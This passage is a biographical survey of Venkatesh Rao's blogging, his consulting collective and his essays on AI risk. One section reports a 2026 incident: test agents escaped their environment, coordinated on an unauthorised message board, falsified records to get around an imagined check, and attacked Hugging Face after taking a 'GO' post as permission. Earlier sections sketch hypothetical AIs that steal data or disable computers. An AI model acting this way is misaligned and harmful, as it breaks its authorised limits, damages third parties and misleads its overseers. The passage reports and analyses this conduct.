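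The commenter had a point, because the same optimistic advice can be good for an investor and bad for an employee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each startup has a 2% chance of a huge success. A firm that backs 100 startups has about an 87% chance of at least one such success if their fates are independent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), while a founder who leaves a job to start one has a 2% chance. Rao could be right that software would transform the economy even if most people who started companies because they believed it lost money.

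None of this shows that his claims were false. He disclosed the contract when he launched the essays, and the firm may have hired someone who already agreed with it. Some of his claims can also be checked regardless of who paid. When a commenter thought software had already eaten the world, he replied that it had barely begun and predicted that almost all ride-hailing would eventually go through apps. In the same reply he dismissed the Singularity, the idea of a runaway leap in machine intelligence, as "a meaningless red herring".

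The money more likely affected his choice of subject and the company he kept while writing about it. He said that hundreds of debates, mostly with people from the software industry, had made him take clear positions, which did not come naturally to him. In the launch post he told readers that the choice was to eat or be eaten. The essays are probably a better guide to what optimistic people in software believed in 2015 than to who would lose from software. The arrangement followed his 2011 rule, since a client paid and the public read for free, but this time the free writing developed the client's own slogan.

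### Guest writers, Refactor Camp and two essays

Ribbonfarm had meanwhile stopped being a one-person blog. Ribbonfarm's *Full Archive* includes posts by Renée DiResta, who studies online disinformation, and the artist Ian Cheng. Sarah Perry, an essayist with a particular interest in ritual, was another regular contributor. She also spoke at the last Refactor Camp, the annual meeting for the blog's readers and writers. The camps had short talks followed by open discussion, with no panels, and Ribbonfarm lists seven of them:

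| Year | Place | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | San Francisco Zoo | Generativity and captivity |
| 2013 | San Francisco Zoo | Jailbreaking the Bay Area |
| 2014 | Computer History Museum, Mountain View | Computing and culture |
| 2015 | Plethora, a workshop in San Francisco | Narrative |
| 2016 | Online | Weird political economy |
| 2018 | GasPedal Ranch, Austin | Cryptoeconomics and blockchain |
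| 2019 | Philosophie, Santa Monica | Escaping reality |

The first was a single Saturday, with seven talks and a long walk to the Pacific. The last was the largest, with about 120 people. That was a tiny number compared with the blog's monthly traffic, but they were willing to give up a weekend to attend.

*The Premium Mediocre Life of Maya Millennial* (2017) reached a much wider audience. Rao used "premium mediocre" for ordinary things with a touch of luxury, such as truffle oil on cheap food. Maya, a young professional he invented, lives in an expensive city and buys these things to look as if she is on her way up. Rao did not think she was a fool, because although she cannot afford the life her parents expect for her, keeping up appearances reassures them and keeps her in places where a lucky break might come. In the following months, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and the Swiss paper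 NZZ am Sonntag profiled Rao, the second with a headline about Nespresso and truffle oil.

In *The Internet of Beefs* (2020), Rao compared arguments on social media to feudal warfare. Well-known "knights" lead crowds of mostly anonymous "mooks" into feuds, or beefs, with rival crowds. He thought these feuds last because the people in them don't want to win or settle them, since fighting gives them a sense of who they are, which they would lose if the fight ended. If he was right, better evidence or politer debate would do little to stop a beef. The essay is less convincing about disputes in which one side wants something specific, such as a refund or a change in the law, and would stop fighting once it got it.

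### From Art of Gig to the Yak Collective

Rao was a 2019–20 fellow of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, where he returned to the subject of *Tempo*. He planned to study whether a century-old culture of shared clock time was giving way to "multitemporality", in which groups of people live by different senses of time.

He was also writing Art of Gig, a newsletter for independent consultants that mixed advice with fiction. In *Model Questions vs. Actor Questions*, he told beginners not to agonise over things like which kind of company to register, because the good-enough answers were obvious and worrying distracted them from better questions. In early 2020 the newsletter increasingly covered the pandemic and a project Rao was starting with three other consultants, Tom Critchlow, Paul Millerd and Pamela Hobart.

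Critchlow (2020) announced the Yak Collective on 30 April 2020, the day it opened to the public. Its first report, *Don't Waste the Reboot*, offered organisations 25 ideas for getting through the pandemic. Millerd led the work, and 21 people contributed, most of whom had never worked together. They produced the report and a website in about two weeks.

In *The Yak Collective Rises*, Rao wrote that independent consultants rarely win large projects because clients doubt they can put together a big team, and because subcontracts, insurance and payments are a nuisance to arrange. At Xerox he had led 10 to 12 people for nearly three years, but as a free agent he had never worked with more than one or two subcontractors, for a few months at most. He admitted he had no idea how to build a 12-person team out of a loose network without copying the companies its members had left. He had studied when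 agents should form a team in his dissertation, and now faced that question with people who had other clients and could leave whenever they liked. He planned for members to write six reports in six months to build trust in one another and get clients' attention.

The network grew quickly. An early version of the Yak Collective's home page offered the services of more than 300 consultants, coaches and freelancers. In September Critchlow quoted Rao's prediction that shared networks would dominate independent consulting. But the consulting "didn't quite work out as planned", according to the group's own history. The group probably missed its target for reports too. Its current home page lists four projects from the pandemic, including a report on working from home and an anthology of very short stories about the future by more than 30 consultants.

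The Collective became a place for people to study and build things together in their spare time. It has no overall mission and no formal way of joining. People turn up to a weekly meeting on Discord, a chat service, and keep coming. The Collective's *Yak Governance Studies Sequence* describes one group, which reads in silence for 15 minutes and then talks for 45. In its first year that group worked through 49 readings and turned them into a guide to governing online organisations. After the next round of readings its members could not agree on what they had learned, so they published a set of loosely connected essays.

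Another group, the Yak Robotics Garage, has built small rovers since 2021, when it held a remote-controlled race in Tokyo. Rao is one of its builders. The Yak Collective's *Robotics tinkering for everyone* describes the group's plan to have a two-wheeled rover in the Mojave desert by 2025. The group seems to have missed that date, because Yak Robotics Garage's *Mars/Moon Rovers* still lists the Mojave as the next step after a home rover costing under $150. The group has working hardware and software that lets a language model send commands to a rover, but reaching the moon and Mars remains an aspiration.

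The Yak Collective was still active in 2026. Its newsletter records meetings in most weeks from mid-January to early March, and Rao took part in at least two in July. Yak Collective's *Text and spectacle in Somalia* (2026), an AI-generated summary, covers one meeting's discussion of how Somalia's government chose an official script that suited its typewriters. Yak Collective's *Distributed snapshots and global states* (2026) summarises the other meeting, where the group read a classic paper on how to record the state of a computer network when nobody can look at all of it at once. Rao compared the problem to several photographers each taking a picture of part of a flock of birds, then having to combine the pictures without counting any bird twice.

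## The Contraptions newsletter and his writing on AI, 2019–2026

Rao started the newsletter alongside the *Breaking Smart* essays and has continued it since both the essays and Ribbonfarm ended. On his About page, he says he called it Breaking Smart from 2015 to 2019, Ribbonfarm Studio from 2019 to 2024, and Contraptions from October 2024. The 2019 date probably refers to when he moved the mailing list to Substack, a newsletter platform, rather than when he changed the name. In a pandemic episode of the podcast now listed as *Ribbonfarm Studio*, he still called the show the Breaking Smart podcast, so the second name seems to date from 2020 or 2021.

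Rao turned on paid subscriptions on 19 March 2020. Two months later, in *A little gift* (Rao, 2020), he wrote that they were going "gratifyingly well", but he shared the numbers only with paying subscribers. Charging for posts reversed the choice he had made for Ribbonfarm in 2011. He removed the paywall in late 2025 because he still wanted to earn money from writing but didn't like designing it to fit behind a paywall. Payment is now voluntary, and he pauses billing when he takes a break, once or twice a year.

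### Closing Ribbonfarm

In *Ribbonfarm is Retiring* (Rao, 2024), Rao announced that the blog would publish nothing new after 13 November 2024, his 50th birthday. He had been considering this for a couple of years and gave no single reason. He thought the age of blogs, roughly 2000 to 2020, was over, and that much of internet life had moved to the "cozyweb", his 2019 word for private and semi-private places such as group chats, Discord servers and newsletters.

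His own habits had changed in the same way. After *The Internet of Beefs* in January 2020, he stopped trying to write posts that would go viral. From late 2021 he used the blog more like a notebook, and he stopped posting actively on Twitter when Elon Musk bought it in 2022. He didn't feel at home on Substack either, because he thought the prospect of a reliable income made writers there behave respectably. He worried, half seriously, about where he would put his random two-by-two diagrams.

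Rao also had an economic explanation, which began as a joke with friends. Drew Austin, an early contributor, had suggested that Ribbonfarm was a product of ZIRP, the zero interest rate policy that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Low rates let investors fund platforms that spread bloggers' work for free. When rates rose, the platforms charged writers to reach readers, and those who would not pay retreated to the cozyweb.

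The dates only partly fit this explanation. The US central bank kept its interest rate near zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015 and then raised it gradually, which fits Rao's view that the open platforms began to go bad around 2017. But it cut the rate back to near zero in March 2020 and left it there for two years, and the blogs did not revive. Low rates may have helped blogs spread, but they do not seem to have been enough to bring them back.

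In *Ribbonfarm Resurrected*, Rao later counted 1,116 posts on Ribbonfarm, slightly fewer than the total in the archive's own summary. He had written 875 of them, Sarah Perry had written 45, and the rest of the 60 contributors had written the others. People other than Rao wrote four of the ten posts that spread most widely, by a measure based mainly on the link-sharing sites Hacker News and Reddit.

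By the time the blog closed, Rao was also running the Summer of Protocols, a research programme that began in 2023 with money from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. A protocol here is a set of shared rules, such as those for queues or email, that lets people or machines deal with one another without someone directing every exchange. The subject is close to his doctoral work on how several vehicles coordinate. The programme led to a magazine called Protocolized, and in February 2026 Rao advertised a Protocolized workshop on "AI-forward writing and publishing". That October he introduced another magazine, Monstrous Times.

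### Artificial time

Rao had dismissed the Singularity in 2015. On 11 May 2021, he offered an alternative in *Superhistory, Not Superintelligence*, proposing to think of AI as "artificial time" that people can attach to their own minds.

The argument rests on how much more computing power it takes to train a model than to use it. To train a model, a company runs an enormous amount of recorded experience through very expensive computers. The finished model can often run on a phone, so the phone's owner can draw on more experience than anyone could collect in a lifetime. Human teachers cannot offer this, because they pass on their conclusions without all the raw experience behind them.

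His example was Magnus Carlsen, who took the world chess title from Viswanathan Anand in 2013. Carlsen had grown up playing against strong chess programs. Rao suggested that this made him about 200 years old as a player, though he was 21 years younger than Anand. Rao admitted that he had made up the 200 figure. The example is weaker than it looks, because Carlsen also beat rivals his own age, who had the same programs.

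Rao thought ordinary human lives contained surprisingly little information. A town of 10,000 people lives through a million person-years in a century, but he guessed that this might amount to only 230 years of distinct experience, since most residents do much the same things. AI could avoid this repetition by generating its own experience, as AlphaGo Zero did when it learned the board game Go by playing against itself. He expected someone to build a hiring system this way soon and so eliminate the biases that models learn from human decisions. But a game of Go ends with a known winner, while a company may wait years to learn whether it hired the right person and rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done.

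On Twitter, in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Rao presented the essay as an attempt at "chemistry, not alchemy". He also gave a lecture based on it for the Strelka Institute, according to *Superhistory Redux* (Rao, 2021). Measuring AI in years of experience does not make it safer. A rival with a thousand years of practice at breaking into computers would still be alarming. Rao's picture is reassuring mostly because he attaches the extra time to a person, who decides what to do with it, so it is less reassuring about systems that act for long periods on their own.

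### Does danger require an inner life?

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), Rao accepted ordinary fears about AI, such as drones killing more efficiently or a bad software update causing pile-ups, and thought engineers could handle them in the usual ways. But he rejected the fear that a superintelligent machine will pursue its own aims and destroy humanity. He argued that people arrive at this fear by taking a trait they see in themselves, such as intelligence or intention, and imagining a "super" version of it in a machine. He called this hyperanthropomorphic projection.

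The main step in Rao's argument concerns consciousness. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had asked what it is like to be a bat. Rao held that a "super" trait makes sense only in something that has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that thing. In his account, a baby becomes such a thing by sorting its sensations into itself and an outside world, which it can do because they come from a real world. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, learned from text scraped from the internet. Rao called such data a junk-heap that is not about anything in the way a baby's field of vision is about the world. He concluded that there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3, and that a superintelligent GPT-3 makes no more sense than a superintelligent shade of blue.

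Rao left open the possibility that machines could have experiences. He imagined replacing a salamander's neurons one at a time with silicon circuits that did the same job, and found no good reason why its experience must disappear along the way. He thought a robot with a body to protect might be a start toward machine experience. But he considered getting from there to an AI that deserved special fear about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

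Rao also made fun of people who infer intelligence from a single measure, such as how many moves ahead a program looks. He wrote that a printed bus timetable arguably thinks 1,000 moves ahead. A reader in LessWrong's discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* pointed out that a timetable cannot correct itself when roadworks close the street. That ability to adjust is close to what worries people about AI, because a system that changes its plan when something gets in the way can be hard to stop, whether or not it feels anything.

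Another reader there said that consciousness had very little to do with the fears people on LessWrong usually describe. A program that is good at hacking and has the job of raising a fund's profits may well steal information if that would raise profits and nothing in its objective counts against theft. It needs a goal and the competence to pursue it, and the harm to its victims is the same whether or not it is conscious. To rule this out, Rao's essay needs the further premise that only something with worldlike experience can act very effectively in the world. Rao did suggest this, but it is a claim about what systems can do, and people can test it without settling anything about consciousness.

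Steven Byrnes, who also replied on LessWrong, was willing to grant that powerful AI needs a robot body, but wrote that people would then build it one sooner or later. He asked whether Rao thought that nobody would make such an AI, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it would not be able to.

Someone copied the question into the comments under Rao's essay, and Rao mostly answered that the AI would not be able to. He argued that a hundred times more computing power would not make an AI a hundred times more effective, because the world is hard to act in however fast you think. He suspected that the benefits level off and that humans are already near the limit, which might be why evolution has not produced anything smarter. He thought dealing with such an AI would at worst be like dealing with sharks or the Covid virus.

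This is a better argument than the one in the essay, because it is about competence. But the evidence from evolution is thin, because brains are limited by the food an animal can find and, in humans, by the size of the birth canal, and neither limit applies to a data centre. The comparison with Covid also helps his critics, since the virus has no mind and killed millions of people.

Another commenter described a program that copies itself, coordinates perfectly with its copies and disables most of the world's computers. Rao thought normal risk management could cover this too, as it covers reactor meltdowns. The commenter replied that people survive a meltdown and learn from it, whereas a failure with more capable AI might leave nobody to learn. Their disagreement was now about whether people could recover from the first serious failure, and had little to do with inner experience. Rao considered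 further debate largely futile and was content to wait and see who was right.

Rao did not mean that ordinary engineering risks are small. In June 2023, after the Titan submersible imploded with five people aboard, he compared AI risk to that kind of failure. Bownds (2023) quotes him in *Managing the risks of AI in pragmatic ways* as calling AI risk "an important matter" but saying that "lurid theological conceptions" of it are useless for managing it.

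### A camera for data

In his third long argument, *A Camera, Not an Engine* (2023), Rao turned from what AI might do to what it is. He now thought that calling it artificial time "seems off". He argued that a modern model is an instrument for seeing what is already in a large body of data, much as the Webb telescope shows what is already in the sky. The title reverses that of a book by Donald MacKenzie, who argued that economic theories help produce the behaviour they seem only to describe.

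Rao thought this because the methods look too simple for their results. The code behind a language model is short compared with that of older AI programs, but the data is vast, and he had read that the best models differ mainly in their training data. If so, the intelligence must come from the data. He therefore took "7 billion parameters" to describe how much data a model can measure, like the length of a tape measure. He also imagined training models on other things, such as the Sun, so that people could ask it where it might flare up next.

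Rao inferred that a model may be only about as clever as its data allows, which would rule out an intelligence that grows without limit. His own example from 2021, AlphaGo Zero, makes this doubtful, because it produced its own data by playing and so wasn't limited by human records of Go. Rao could count those games as data too, but then his claim would hardly limit how clever a system can become, because a system that can make more data can keep raising its own limit.

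In *A Camera, Not an Engine II* (2026), he extended the idea to AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. An agent acts, compares the result with what it expected and uses the difference to decide what to do next, which is the feedback loop from his engineering training. Rao called an agent camera-like when it observes more than it acts, and engine-like when it acts more than it observes. An engine-like agent gets little feedback and produces side effects that its user may not care about but other people do. The problem is hard to see in chess, because no new pieces appear on the board. On this account, an agent can do harm through action and inattention without experiencing anything.

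### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that some 700 took part in the attack. Rao's essay of 31 August is about how people explained the incident. He labelled it AI-assisted, so a model may have written some of the phrasing.

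He named one error after Walter Mitty, James Thurber's daydreamer, who needs only a small cue to imagine a whole adventure. The agents made this mistake when they inferred from a paper about the test that a hidden check would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. No such check existed, but they organised a great deal of work around it, including falsifying records. Another agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised harm, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a deadline, it treated the message as permission and went ahead.

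Rao thought human commentators were making similar mistakes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had written about the agents as a civilisation with its own Philip of Macedon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw the incident as what rationalists had predicted, and Rao complained that Mowshowitz counted even the agents' false theory partly in their favour. METR's researchers had needed AI agents to analyse the evidence, and those agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying.

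Rao was also dissatisfied with the sceptics. The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf had stressed OpenAI's poor defences, and Rao agreed that these explained the escape but not, in his view, why agents had divided up work and passed on discoveries. He proposed fixing the security, giving many agents difficult separate tasks and a safe shared message board, and seeing whether they organised themselves again.

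He concluded that the agents had clearly planned for themselves and had organised themselves to some extent, but that nobody had shown them inventing a final goal of their own. His view had changed since 2022, when he thought a model trained on internet data might at most be dangerous like a disturbed person with a brick. He now called language-model agents extremely capable hackers. He still objected to talk of their excitement or frustration, but he no longer thought that inner experience had to be established before discussing what they could do.

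He has changed his views less on goals, and the point about final goals is not very reassuring. These agents did harm while doing a task that people had given them, and the fund's program would do harm in the same way.

Two posts from September 2026 show where Rao stood on AI policy. One is titled "The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing" and subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* explains pacing as slowing progress towards fully automated AI research. Rao's title suggests that he favoured pacing as a way to get further with AI, which is not the usual safety argument.

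The other, *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), is about the rationalists and the institutions that grew up around them. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and the subtitle is "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." Rao traced Ribbonfarm's "postrationalist" label to a map of blogs that Scott Alexander drew in 2014. He had once found the rationalist community mostly harmless and easy to ignore. He now took it seriously because it had become too big and consequential, which did not mean he had accepted its case.

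### Writing with AI

Rao published both September posts under a new policy on AI writing. He had been experimenting with it since early 2025, usually publishing his prompts and putting the AI-assisted essays in a separate section, Sloptraptions. The newsletter was about half AI-assisted and half handwritten, according to an earlier description of it.

Around March 2026 he finished rebuilding Ribbonfarm as a read-only archive. The work took half his AI-assisted programming time for almost four months and less than a couple of hundred dollars in fees to AI companies, and it saves him about $1,500 a year in hosting. The site has a chatbot, vgr_zirp, named after his Twitter handle and the years of near-zero interest rates. When someone asks it a question, a search finds relevant passages in his old posts, tweets and books, and a language model writes an answer from them. He had considered training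 a model to write like him, but decided that one that wrote more plainly and was given the relevant passages would be more useful. At first the chatbot relied too heavily on his tweets. He offered it as the best he could do for people who had complained on X, formerly Twitter, that his new writing "sucks".

He was still writing some essays by hand that summer, including the second *Camera* essay, in which he explained that he did not yet have the skill to make AI do the job. He divided authors into those who write to think and those who write for the sake of the words. He put himself in the first group and said he would happily hand such essays over to AI once the tools and his skills allowed it.

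On 5 September 2026 he declared the newsletter "fully AI-native" and stopped labelling individual posts for AI use. He says he now uses AI at every stage, usually through ChatGPT, so some of the wording of the policy statement may be a model's. His reasons are that the technology has matured, that readers have learned how to read its output, and that it is now about as trustworthy as he is, because he was always a sloppy writer. He had meant the labels to help people experiment along with him, and says they were never ethical disclosure, though some readers praised them as that. Others took them as an admission that the work was worse.

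Rao leaves most of the model's verbal habits alone, though he makes it write longer paragraphs. He admits that the result has less of his personality and tells readers who valued it that they are out of luck. But working this way lets him attempt bigger theories in fields he knows little about.

Rao compares labeling writing as AI-assisted to labeling it as spellchecked. Unlike a spellchecker, though, a model can supply claims and arguments. This difference matters most in the unfamiliar fields he now wants to enter, where he is less likely to notice the model's mistakes. He tells readers who still want to know whether he used AI to try Pangram, which estimates whether a model wrote a passage. Its estimate does not show whether Rao checked the passage.

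The change does not seem to have driven readers away. The last twelve labelled essays, from December 2025 to August 2026, had a median of 26 likes, while the first twelve posts under the new policy had a median of about 60. The labelled essays probably went to fewer people, so the difference is poor evidence that the writing improved. "Cognitive Mercantilism", a 25 October post comparing panic about AI with the anxieties of early capitalism, got 935 likes, four times as many as "Discworld Rules", the 2025 post that had topped the newsletter's list of popular posts early in the year.
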